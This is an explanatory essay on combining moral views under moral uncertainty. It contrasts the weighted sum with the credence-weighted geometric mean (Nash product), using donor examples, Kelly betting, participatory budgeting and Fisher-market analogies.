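# Combining moral views by a geometric mean instead of a weighted sum

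## What are the two ways of combining moral views?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. A traveller deciding whether to pack a raincoat does not know whether it will rain. A diner may know everything about farms and nutrition and still not know whether eating meat is wrong. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, start from cases like these and separate two senses of "should". In one sense, the diner should do whatever the correct moral theory says. In the other, she should do what is appropriate given how likely she finds each theory, just as it can be sensible to pack a raincoat on a day that turns out dry. Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, deny that "should" has this second sense in moral questions. Philosophers who work on combining moral views assume that it does, and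 ask what rule the uncertain person should follow.

A moral view here is a moral theory that the agent thinks might be correct. Her credence in a view is the probability she gives to its being correct, and her credences sum to 1. Each view also has a numerical scale for rating her options. The scale's unit and zero are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so measuring how well an option satisfies the view requires choosing a zero point. Satisfaction is then how far the option's rating is above that point.

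The running example is a donor who has 100 to give away, with credence 0.6 in a human-focused view and 0.4 in an animal-focused view. Each view's satisfaction equals the amount given to its cause, so it is linear in money and zero when that cause receives nothing. Linearity is a fair assumption for a private donor. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) adopt it in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* because one person's fortune is small compared with global spending on a cause, so the last dollar does about as much good as the first.

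### Adding and multiplying

The weighted sum multiplies each view's value for an option by the agent's credence in that view and adds the results. Writing p₁, p₂ and so on for the credences and u₁(a), u₂(a) and so on for the views' values for option a, the agent picks the option with the highest

p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a).

Philosophers usually call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral view. The main argument for the rule is an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. That theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Defenders of the weighted sum see no reason to treat uncertainty about morality differently.

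To add values from different views, the donor needs a common unit. Suppose that one unit on the human scale matters exactly as much as one unit on the animal scale. If h per cent of the money goes to humans and the rest to animals, the weighted sum is 0.6h + 0.4(100 − h) = 40 + 0.2h. Each percentage point moved from animals to humans adds 0.2 to the sum, however much humans already have, so the donor should give humans everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues reach the same result with different numbers. They take 60% credence in a view on which deworming is five times as choiceworthy, dollar for dollar, as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view that reverses the ratio. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming, the sum is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when deworming gets all the money. A split could still have the highest sum if one of the causes had diminishing returns, but the shares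 would then depend on those returns and would match the credences only by chance.

The geometric mean multiplies where the sum adds. The agent raises each view's satisfaction to the power of her credence in it, multiplies the results together, and picks the option with the highest

u₁(a)^p₁ × u₂(a)^p₂ × … × uₙ(a)^pₙ.

Each u is a view's satisfaction, measured from that view's zero point, and must not be negative. Economists call this expression a weighted Nash product. Because the credences sum to 1, it is a true average. For example, if every view's satisfaction is 50, the geometric mean is 50.

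For the donor the quantity to maximize is h^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4. The two rules score some of her possible splits as follows.

| To humans / to animals | Weighted sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 56 | 45.9 |
| 60 / 40 | 52 | 51.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 / 100 | 40 | 0 |

The weighted sum increases steadily toward the top row. The geometric mean is highest at 60 for humans and 40 for animals, which matches the donor's credences. It falls to zero at either extreme because one of the factors being multiplied is zero.

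Taking logarithms shows what drives the difference. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing

p₁ log u₁(a) + p₂ log u₂(a) + … + pₙ log uₙ(a).

This is again a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of the satisfactions. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80, because both are doublings. When the donor moves from a 90/10 split to an 80/20 split, the human view loses a ninth of its satisfaction while the animal view's satisfaction doubles. The doubling outweighs the loss even though the donor has less credence in the animal view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this pattern as a kind of risk aversion about morality. An agent who follows the geometric mean will give up some of the total to avoid doing very badly by a view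 that might be right.

Both rules use all of the agent's credences. A cruder rule, "my favourite theory", follows only the view with the highest credence. In the example it gives everything to humans, as the weighted sum does, but its result depends on how one counts views. If the human view is split into two variants that agree completely about this donation, each with credence 0.3, the animal view becomes the favourite at 0.4. The split does not affect the other two rules, because 0.3h + 0.3h = 0.6h and h^0.3 × h^0.3 = h^0.6.

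### Lotteries, unanimity and independence

The dispute between the two rules is about how they handle chance. A lottery is an option whose outcome depends on chance with known probabilities. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the example of Mr Smith, who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. A view's satisfaction with a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its satisfaction with each possible outcome.

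Suppose the donor, instead of dividing her money, uses a chance device that sends all 100 to humans with probability 0.6 and all 100 to animals with probability 0.4. The lottery's expected value is 60 on the human view and 40 on the animal view, the same as the values of the actual 60/40 split. Because the geometric mean takes each view's expectation before multiplying, it scores both options at 51.0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule. They report that many people feel a strong pull toward splitting a charitable budget when they are morally torn, which a rule that recommends splitting seems to capture. But they doubt that the same people would be just as happy to stake the whole budget on a weighted coin. They describe the evidence for the pull as anecdotal, and their doubt about the coin also rests on intuition. Whatever people's intuitions, though, when values are linear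 the rule gives the same score to dividing the money and to gambling with it in the same proportions.

Two conditions on choice among lotteries matter here. The first is unanimity, which economists call ex ante Pareto. It requires that if one option has a higher expected score than another on every view, the agent does not choose the lower-scoring option. Dividing money among views in proportion to credence can violate this condition. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who gives equal credence to a view on which additional births make the world better and a view on which they make it worse. Each view has a scale on which spending everything on its favourite programme scores 10. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel and the result scores zero on both views. Buying malaria nets instead would score 3 on both, so unanimity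 forbids the split. The weighted sum and the geometric mean both respect unanimity, because raising the score on every view raises both the sum and the product.

The other condition is independence. Imagine someone who would rather eat at an Italian restaurant than at a Thai one this evening. She has to book now, and there is a one-in-two chance that work will keep her late, in which case she will eat a sandwich at her desk whichever table she has booked. It would be odd for her to book the Thai restaurant because of the sandwich. If work keeps her, the booking makes no difference. If it does not, she faces the choice she started with, and in that choice she prefers Italian. The independence axiom generalizes this reasoning. For any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above zero, an agent who prefers L to M must also prefer

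a chance p of L and otherwise N

to

a chance p of M and otherwise N.

Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, never changes which of the two she prefers. (A similarly named condition in Nash's theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is a different requirement. It says that removing options nobody would have chosen leaves the choice as it was, and it has nothing to do with chance.)

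The best-known result in decision theory depends heavily on independence. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when an agent's preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing an expected value. *VNM Theorem*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, lists four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). The fourth axiom is independence. According to the theorem, an agent who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of a single utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

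An expected value is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged. An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore cannot strictly prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. The donor who maximizes the geometric mean has such a preference, because giving all 100 to humans scores 0, giving all 100 to animals scores 0, and the chance device that picks between them scores 51.0. She therefore cannot satisfy all four axioms, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that independence is one of those she violates. The weighted sum satisfies independence whatever common unit the agent adopts.

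### Where the product comes from

Nash introduced the product to work out how two people who can both gain by cooperating will divide the gain. He set a few conditions for a fair bargain and proved that the only outcome meeting them is the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over what each would have without agreement. Later theorists added exponents for bargainers of unequal strength. Six years after Nash, Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, arrived at the logarithmic form from the theory of communication. His gambler receives unreliable advance information about results and reinvests his winnings. The gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital by dividing his stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Kelly explicitly said that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because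 of how much the gambler values money. That reason has no obvious counterpart in a single decision between moral views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in a draft of 2019 that they published in 2024, replaced Nash's bargainers with moral views and used credences as the exponents. They tentatively concluded that the result is inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on LessWrong, was far more favourable. He grouped Nash bargaining and Kelly betting with other techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average, and he titled one post "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational". Kaczmarek and colleagues then built a different bargaining model, in which each view owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it and may trade with the others. Nash's product settles the terms of any trade, and the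 zero point is what would happen if each view spent its own share.

Nash assumed independence for each bargainer but not for the pair, and he allowed that a fair bargain might be an agreement to "use a probability method to decide who is to gain". In the donor's problem, moral views take the place of the bargainers. Each view obeys independence, and the violation appears only when she combines them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation as an objection in its own right, because any rule that really differs from the weighted sum must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory, a claim related to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. But the donor is one person making one choice, and the reasoning about the restaurant booking seems to apply to her as much as to anyone. This leaves open whether violating independence discredits the geometric mean, or whether the geometric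 mean shows that independence is the wrong demand to make of someone dividing her concern among several moral views.

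## Why does the geometric mean divide a budget in proportion to credence?

Under the geometric mean, the donor's best split is 60/40, which matches her credences in the two views. A few lines of calculus show that the same holds for any number of views and any credences, as long as each view values a different cause and is satisfied in proportion to the money that cause receives.

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the fractions of the budget that go to the views' causes. The donor maximizes

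p₁ log x₁ + p₂ log x₂ + … + pₙ log xₙ, where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1.

The slope of log x is 1/x, so a small addition to xᵢ raises the sum at a rate of pᵢ/xᵢ. If this rate were higher for one cause than for another, she could raise the sum by moving money from the second to the first. So at the best split, pᵢ/xᵢ is the same number λ for every view, and pᵢ = λxᵢ. The credences and the fractions each add up to 1, so λ = 1 and xᵢ = pᵢ.

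At a 50/50 split, the next dollar adds 0.6/50 = 0.012 if it goes to humans and 0.4/50 = 0.008 if it goes to animals, so the donor should move money toward humans. At 70/30 the figures are about 0.009 and 0.013, so she should move some back. At 60/40 both are 0.01. This split is the only peak, because the slope of the logarithm falls steadily as the amount grows.

The best split doesn't depend on the units each view uses. If the human view rates every dollar at 5 instead of 1, its satisfaction is 5x instead of x, and log 5x equals log 5 + log x. The log 5 is the same for every split, so it doesn't change which one is best.

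With three or more views, only the logarithm always divides the budget in proportion to credence. Suppose the agent maximized p₁f(x₁) + p₂f(x₂) + … for some smooth function f. At the best split, pᵢ times the slope of f at xᵢ would be equal across views. For the shares to match any set of credences, the slope of f at p must be proportional to 1/p, so f must be a logarithm. If f were the square root instead, the shares would be proportional to the squares of the credences, and the donor would give about 69 to humans and 31 to animals.

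### Kelly's horse race

Kelly's gambler solves the same problem. Let pᵢ be the probability that horse i wins, bᵢ the fraction of his capital that he bets on it, and oᵢ the odds, meaning the dollars he gets back for each dollar bet if it wins. When horse i wins he loses his other bets, and his capital becomes bᵢoᵢ times what it was. The expected logarithm of that multiple is

p₁ log b₁o₁ + … + pₙ log bₙoₙ = (p₁ log b₁ + … + pₙ log bₙ) + (p₁ log o₁ + … + pₙ log oₙ).

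Only the first bracket contains the bets. It is the donor's sum with b in place of x, so the best bets equal the probabilities. As Kelly put it, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" The odds affect how fast his money grows but not how he should divide it.

| Kelly's gambler | The donor |
|---|---|
| Horse | Moral view |
| Probability that the horse wins | Credence in the view |
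| Fraction of capital bet on the horse | Fraction of the budget given to the view's cause |
| Odds on the horse | Satisfaction per dollar, in the view's own units |
| Capital if the horse wins | The view's satisfaction |
| Going broke if the horse wins | Leaving the view with zero |

Kelly's result assumes that the racetrack takes no cut. A gambler who bets on every horse in proportion to 1/oᵢ then gets his money back whichever horse wins, so he can bet all his capital and still, in effect, hold some of it back. If the track takes a cut, these cancelling bets lose money, and how much he should leave unbet depends on the odds.

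The simplest race is a coin toss with a 0.6 probability of heads. A dollar bet on the correct side returns two dollars, and a dollar bet on the other side returns nothing. The gambler bets 0.6 of his capital on heads and 0.4 on tails, so he ends the round with 1.2 times his capital if the coin lands heads and 0.8 times if it lands tails. The bet on tails cancels 0.4 of the bet on heads, so he would get the same result by betting 0.2 on heads and keeping the rest. The expected logarithm of the multiple is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020, which is growth of about 2% a round. After 100 rounds with 60 heads and 40 tails, he has about 7.5 times his starting capital.

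Staking everything on heads raises the expected value of his capital by 20% a round, against 4% for the divided bet. But after ten rounds he has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. In that case he has 1,024 times his starting capital, which accounts for the entire expectation. If he plays forever he will, in Kelly's words, be "broke with probability one". Kelly also showed that in an endless game the gambler who bets 0.2 of his capital each round will eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

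### Why the growth argument does not carry over

Kelly's argument applies only if winnings compound and chance settles a long series of bets one by one. Neither condition holds for a donor who gives away 100 every year. The money she gives to animals this year does not increase next year's budget, and she does not find out at the end of the year whether the human-focused view is correct. If that view is correct, it is correct every year. So if she gives everything to humans for fifty years, she is right every year or wrong every year, and her luck does not average out as it would over a series of separate bets.

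Kelly described a gambler who cannot compound because his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Kelly concluded that the gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever event has the highest expected return, and that with probability one he would get ahead of anyone who divided the money differently. Kelly's reasoning doesn't support either rule for the donor. The donor's yearly budget resembles the weekly dollar, which might seem to favour the weighted sum, but the conclusion about the weekly dollar also depends on a long run of separate races.

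The same doubt applies to groups of people. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies how a community should spend pooled money and recommends maximizing a weighted product of its members' utilities. It notes that investment theorists defend the logarithm by its performance over time, but that this defence does not seem relevant to combining preferences.

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, a post in his series, Garrabrant gives a different argument for Kelly betting, which he intends to apply even to a single bet. A person has 100 dollars to bet on the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Garrabrant treats her two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, as stakeholders in her decision. If each self controls a share of the money equal to its probability, betting everything on heads takes 40 dollars from the self who sees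 tails. Letting each self bet its own share puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails. The net bet is 20 dollars on heads, which is Kelly's answer.

He also argues that proportional betting is consistent, because two bettors together make the same net bet as one bettor with their combined wealth and average opinion. A second bettor, also with 100 dollars, thinks that the coin lands tails with probability 0.9, so she makes a net bet of 80 on tails. A third has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, which gives him a probability of 0.65 for tails and a net bet of 60 on tails, the same as the combined net bet of the first two. If all three had instead staked everything on the side they thought likelier, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third bettor would have put 200 on tails.

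Donors who split by credence have the same property. If one donor has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, another has 0.1 and 0.9, and each gives 100, they send 70 to humans and 130 to animals in total. A single donor with 200 and the average credences of 0.35 and 0.65 sends the same amounts. Under the weighted sum, with one unit on each view's scale counting equally, the separate donors send 100 to each cause and the single donor sends all 200 to animals. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the totals should differ, since people who pool their opinions have a reason to act differently from people who don't.

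The argument from ownership is harder to apply to moral theories. One of the two possible selves will exist and have to live on whatever money is left, which is not true of a mistaken moral theory. It is not obvious that anyone is wronged when such a theory's cause receives a smaller share of the budget than the agent's credence in it. Garrabrant suggests that "maybe it is better to think of" the money as divided in proportion to credence, but he assumes that credence entitles a view to a share of the budget and does not derive this from anything more basic.

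### When the shares depart from credence

The exact match between shares and credences depends on the two conditions at the start of this section, that satisfaction is proportional to money and that each view values a different cause.

Suppose causes have diminishing returns, so that a fraction x of the budget gives view i a satisfaction of x^aᵢ, with aᵢ between 0 and 1. An extra 1% of money then yields about aᵢ per cent more satisfaction. The logarithm of x^aᵢ is aᵢ log x, so the donor now maximizes a sum of logarithms with weights pᵢaᵢ instead of pᵢ, and the best shares are proportional to pᵢaᵢ. If satisfaction is proportional to money for humans but to its square root for animals, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so humans get 75% of the budget and animals 25%. If both causes have square-root returns, both weights are halved and the split returns to 60/40.

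Different returns also make separate donors divide their money differently from a single donor who has their combined budget and average credences. With the same two causes, the donors from the previous example send about 93 of their 200 to humans when they act separately, while the single donor sends about 104.

The second condition fails when one option satisfies several views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two views, and the agent can also choose any mixture of them. For the donor, the middle option corresponds to a third charity that benefits both humans and animals, and giving it the whole 100 scores 70 on each view. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4 she should give it everything, because the geometric mean is then 70, compared with 51.0 for the 60/40 split between the two specialized charities.

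Suppose her credence in the human view is p, and she moves 1% of the budget from the joint charity to the human one. The human view's satisfaction rises from 70 to 70.3, a gain of 3/7 of a per cent, while the animal view's falls from 70 to 69.3, a loss of 1 per cent. For small changes, the move is worthwhile only if p × 3/7 is greater than 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.7. By symmetry, moving money to the animal charity is worthwhile only if p is below 0.3, so the joint charity gets the whole budget when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

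In these units the weighted sum also favours the joint charity between 0.3 and 0.7, since its score is 70 and the human charity's is 100p. The two rules differ outside that range. Just above 0.7, the weighted sum moves the entire budget to the human charity, while the geometric mean moves it gradually, giving the human charity a fraction (p − 0.7)/0.3. At credence 0.8, a third goes to the human charity and the rest to the joint one, which gives the two views satisfactions of 80 and about 47. If the donor could not divide the money or use a lottery, the geometric mean would pick the joint charity at any credence short of certainty, because each alternative leaves one view at zero. That result depends heavily on where the zero points lie.

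At the racetrack, uncommitted cash corresponds to the joint charity, because the gambler keeps it whichever horse wins. Garrabrant changes his coin example so that a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the two possible selves bet their shares separately, the one who sees heads ends up with 117 dollars and the one who sees tails with 78. Betting against each other now wastes money, so both can gain by holding some back. He proposes that they settle the terms by Nash bargaining, with gains measured from having no money. Maximizing the weighted product gives a single bet of about 17.9 dollars on heads. This leaves 117 dollars after heads, the same as separate betting, and 82.1 after tails, so the self who sees tails receives the whole gain from cooperation.

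### What each view can count on

In both examples, each view does at least as well as it would with its own share of the budget to spend. This is true in general. Suppose that every mixture of two available options is also available, that no satisfaction is negative, and that some option gives every view positive satisfaction. Let x* be an option that maximizes the geometric mean, and let y be any other available option.

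Consider a lottery that gives y with a small probability t and x* otherwise. View i's satisfaction changes from uᵢ(x*) to (1 − t)uᵢ(x*) + t uᵢ(y). Divided by uᵢ(x*), the change is t times (uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x*) − 1). When t is small, the logarithm of the satisfaction changes by almost exactly this amount. Multiplying by the credences and adding gives the change in the agent's objective, which cannot be positive, because x* is already the best option. The credences sum to 1, so

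p₁u₁(y)/u₁(x*) + p₂u₂(y)/u₂(x*) + … + pₙuₙ(y)/uₙ(x*) ≤ 1.

None of the terms on the left is negative, so none of them can exceed 1. Let y be the option that view i ranks highest. Since view i's term is at most 1, pᵢuᵢ(y) is at most uᵢ(x*), so view i gets at least a fraction pᵢ of its maximum. For example, a view with credence 0.4 gets at least 40% of its maximum. The weighted sum guarantees no such minimum, and in the donor's original problem it leaves the animal view with nothing.

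We can also use the inequality to test whether an option is best. If an option passes against every alternative, no alternative has a higher geometric mean, because the weighted average of the logarithms of the ratios cannot exceed the logarithm of their weighted average, which is at most log 1 = 0. For the joint charity at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, giving everything to humans makes the left side 0.6 × 100/70, or about 0.86, and giving everything to animals makes it 0.4 × 100/70, or about 0.57. Both are below 1, so the joint charity passes.

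Groups of views have similar protection when satisfaction is proportional to money. If several views with a combined credence of one half could spend half the budget so that each did better than under x*, then spending the whole budget the same way would give each more than twice its satisfaction under x*. Their terms alone would then add up to more than ½ × 2 = 1, which the inequality rules out. Economists say such an outcome is in the core, meaning that no group can use its own share of the resources to make all its members better off.

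Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, argue that the core captures what fairness requires when residents vote on how to spend a local budget, and they develop an efficient way to compute core outcomes. Brandl and colleagues study people who contribute their own money to a pool, and use each person's contribution as the exponent in the product. Their opening example is an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organization of their choice. If taxpayers could instead list several organizations and the government maximized the total amount going to organizations that people had listed, the most popular one would usually get everything, which maximizing the product avoids. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Bogomolnaia and co-authors which implies that, among rules that add up some function of each person's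 utility, only the product can guarantee that the contributions of people with identical lists go to organizations on those lists.

One of their small examples shows how the product uses overlap in what people value. Two people each contribute 1 unit of money. The first values only project a, at 1 per unit, while the second values a at 1 and b at 3. Maximizing the product of their utilities puts 1.5 into a and 0.5 into b, for utilities of 1.5 and 3. The second person gets the guaranteed half of her maximum of 6, and the first gets three quarters of his maximum of 2. Maximizing the sum instead would put everything into b and give the first person a utility of 0.

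The second person could gain by pretending not to value a, because the pool would then divide equally and she would get 4. Brandl and colleagues accept that their rule is open to this sort of misreporting. The problem is less serious for moral views, since the agent describes all of them herself. But when two views have equal credence, the one on which fewer projects have value can still end up with a larger fraction of its maximum.

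Brandl and colleagues also stress that their participants own the money they put in, so it is easy to see why someone who pays half of it should have a say over half. Credence is not a payment, so the analogy doesn't explain why a view should have a claim in proportion to its credence. The guarantee holds without an explanation because it follows mathematically from the rule.

The result depends on being able to mix options, by dividing money or using a lottery. Committee elections don't allow this, because a candidate is either elected or not. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) starts from the solution in which candidates can hold fractions of a seat, and uses it to prove that a committee in the core exists when there are at most eight voters.

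### The same split as a market outcome

The product is also closely connected with markets, through another model of racetrack betting. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale analysed betting among people who disagree about each horse's chance of winning. As Brown and Lin (2012) restate the model in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, each bettor has a fixed budget and stakes it wherever he thinks the expected return is highest. A horse pays less as more money is bet on it. Eisenberg and Gale proved that there is exactly one set of odds at which nobody wants to change his bets.

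These odds may not match the average opinion. Suppose two bettors have equal budgets, and one thinks the probability of heads is 0.6 while the other thinks it is 0.1. The first puts everything on heads and the second puts everything on tails, so the odds are even, although their average probability for heads is 0.35. Kelly bettors with the same beliefs and budgets would have produced odds that matched the average.

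The same mathematics describes a Fisher market, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods in limited supply. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) sets out the Eisenberg-Gale problem, which is to choose the allocation that maximizes the sum of each buyer's budget times the logarithm of her utility. The solution comes with a price for each good, and at those prices every buyer purchases only goods that give her the most utility per unit of money. According to the version of the theorem in *Matching Markets* (2021), the solutions are exactly the market equilibria when utilities are linear.

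To apply this to moral views, imagine that the donor appoints a trustee for each view and gives each trustee a budget of tokens equal to the donor's credence in that view. The trustees bid for the donor's money and free time. All of the money is worth 3 to the human view and all of the time is worth 1. To the animal view, each is worth 1. The trustee for humans spends 0.6 tokens on the money and the trustee for animals spends 0.4 on the time, so the prices are 0.6 and 0.4. Neither would gain by switching. The trustee for humans gets 3/0.6 = 5 units of satisfaction per token from money and would get 1/0.4 = 2.5 from time. The trustee for animals gets 2.5 from time and would get about 1.7 from money. The views end up with satisfactions of 3 and 1, whereas dividing both the money and the time 60/40 would have given them 2.4 and 0.8.

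The market gives a second reason for the guarantee. The prices of all the goods add up to the total number of tokens, so a trustee with 0.4 of the tokens can always buy 0.4 of each good. She will buy something else only if it is at least as good for her view.

The logarithm appears because the trustees' budgets are fixed, not because either trustee is averse to risk. Each buys whatever gives the most satisfaction per token. A trustee who gets uᵢ units of satisfaction for pᵢ tokens pays pᵢ/uᵢ tokens per unit, which is also the slope of pᵢ log uᵢ. The market therefore gives a view's gains less weight the better the view is already doing, as the geometric mean does.

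In a Fisher market each good benefits only its buyer, so it does not fit the joint charity. The equivalent for shared projects is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person faces personal prices for the projects and, at those prices, everyone wants the same set of projects. According to Brandl and colleagues, Fain and his co-authors proved that the product leads to such an equilibrium when utilities are linear.

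The inequality from the previous section gives the price that view i's trustee pays for each dollar spent on a project. It is pᵢ times the view's satisfaction if that project got the whole budget, divided by the view's satisfaction under x*. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the trustees pay 60 and 40 cents toward each dollar for the joint charity, which covers it exactly. For the human charity, one trustee offers about 86 cents and the other offers nothing, so it gets no money. Multiplying all the animal view's ratings by ten would not change any of these payments, because the factor of ten would appear in both satisfactions and cancel.

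## What does the product need instead of exchange rates between views?

Unlike the weighted sum, the geometric mean doesn't need a common unit for the donor's views. Multiplying all of one view's ratings by a positive number changes every option's score by the same factor, so it never changes her choice. Economists call this scale invariance, and Nash made it one of his conditions for a fair bargain. Adding a constant to all of a view's ratings makes no difference either, because the zero point shifts by the same amount.

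The two rules differ most when one view's numbers are very large. Suppose the donor has credence 0.9 in a human-centred view, on which each dollar for humans does 1 unit of good, and credence 0.1 in a view on which each dollar for insects does 1,000 units and nothing else matters. Under the weighted sum, a dollar for humans adds 0.9 and a dollar for insects adds 100, so insects get the whole budget. The budget switches from humans to insects once the multiplier passes 9. Under the geometric mean, the score is h^0.9 × (1,000 × (100 − h))^0.1, where h is the number of dollars out of 100 that go to humans. The 1,000 multiplies the score of every split by 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so the best split still matches her credences, with $90 for humans and $10 for insects. A multiplier of a billion would scale every score by about 8 and leave the best split unchanged.

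The geometric mean still trades one view's satisfaction against another's, but it yields exchange rates as a result, whereas the weighted sum needs them at the start. At the 90/10 split, the human view's satisfaction is 90 and the insect view's is 10,000, so a 1% change is 0.9 units on the human scale and 100 on the insect scale. If the donor counted 111 insect units as equal to one human unit and then used the weighted sum, a dollar would add 0.9 wherever she sent it, and the 90/10 split would tie for best. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant 2022) proves a general version of this. If lotteries are available and some option gives every view positive satisfaction, there are exchange rates at which the option with the highest geometric mean also has the highest weighted sum. Dividing each view's ratings by its satisfaction with that option gives these rates.

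Garrabrant lists three things that a rule for combining people's preferences might need: a probability for each person, a zero point for each person's scale, and a factor that sets the size of that scale's units. The weighted sum needs the probabilities and the factors. A rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible needs the zero points and the factors. The product needs the probabilities and the zero points, which he considers the easiest pair to find.

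The product also needs each view to rank lotteries by expected value. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that this requirement excludes views that give extra weight to a lottery's worst outcome, and perhaps some views based on duties and prohibitions.

### Large numbers inside a view

Scale invariance stops one view's large numbers from outweighing another view, but it has no effect on large numbers within a view. Suppose that on the donor's second view, a dollar does 1 unit of good if spent on humans and 1,000 units if spent on insects. If she held only this view, she should give everything to insects. The geometric mean gives insects about 10% of the budget if her credence in the view is 0.1, and about 50% if it is 0.5. Helping humans also has value on this view, but the view's influence goes entirely toward helping insects.

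Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is sympathetic to the idea that species makes no moral difference but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even a small chance that they can suffer makes their expected suffering enormous.

The geometric mean can divide the budget of someone like Heiyau differently depending on how she describes her doubt. Say she thinks there is a 1% chance that insects are sentient, and that if they are, a dollar does a million times as much good for them as for humans. If she treats sentience as a question of fact, she has a single moral view, on which a dollar for insects is worth 10,000 times as much in expectation as a dollar for humans, so insects get the whole budget. If she instead has credence 0.01 in a view that counts insects and 0.99 in a view that does not,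 insects get about 1%. The weighted sum gives insects everything under either description, if human welfare counts the same on both views.

### Where to put the zero points

Nash measured people's gains from a zero point, which was what they would have if their negotiations failed. Moral views don't actually negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whatever zero point makes the rule give satisfactory answers. They consider each view's worst available option, doing nothing, and a "random dictator" lottery that picks one view to follow, each with a probability equal to its credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use the proportional split, in which the agent divides resources among the views and spends each share as that view recommends.

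The answers can differ, as in the deworming example from Kaczmarek and colleagues. Suppose their donor, Jane, gives d per cent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens. The result is worth 100 + 4d on the view with credence 0.6 and 500 − 4d on the view with credence 0.4. Spending nothing is worth zero on both scales. As before, the weighted sum is highest when Jane gives everything to deworming.

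If the zero point is spending nothing, Jane maximizes 0.6 log(100 + 4d) + 0.4 log(500 − 4d). The two satisfactions always add up to 600, and their geometric mean is highest when this total is split in proportion to credence, as 360 and 240, at d = 65. If the zero point is instead each view's worst way of spending the money, Jane subtracts 100 from both ratings, because each view rates spending everything on the other charity at 100. The satisfactions are now 4d and 400 − 4d, which add up to 400, so the geometric mean is highest when they are 240 and 160, at d = 60.

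The random dictator lottery sends everything to deworming with probability 0.6 and everything to soup kitchens with probability 0.4. Its expected ratings are 340 and 260, the same as the ratings of the 60/40 split. Any other split is below the zero point on one view, so Jane again gives 60% to deworming.

| Zero point | Rating on the deworming view | Rating on the soup-kitchen view | Share for deworming |
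|---|---|---|---|
| Spending nothing | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Each view's worst way of spending the money | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| Random dictator | 340 | 260 | 60% |
| Proportional split | 340 | 260 | 60% |

The extra 5% in the first row comes from partial agreement between the views. Each view values a dollar given to the other charity a fifth as much as a dollar given to its own favourite. If that fraction were a half, deworming would get 80%, and at two-thirds or more deworming would get everything, because the soup-kitchen view would lose little. If the zero is set at each view's worst option, deworming's share stays at 60% however small the disagreement is.

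Another drawback of using the worst option as the zero point is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a view that counts all species and a view that counts only humans. The two views rate cash transfers at 10 and 10, a campaign for veganism at 20 and 0, and eradicating a disease at 15 and 9, so their zero points are 10 and 0. If his credences are equal, he should fund the disease project, because it is the only option that each view rates above its zero point.

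A fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals, which rates −50 on the all-species view and 0 on the other. This lowers the all-species zero point to −50. Cash transfers now have satisfactions of 60 and 10, and the disease project has 65 and 9. With equal credences, plain products give the same order as geometric means, so cash transfers win with a product of 600 against 585. To prevent the new proposal from changing the choice, Abdullah can first remove any option that is worse than some alternative on one view and no better on the other. This restores the old zero points and the old choice.

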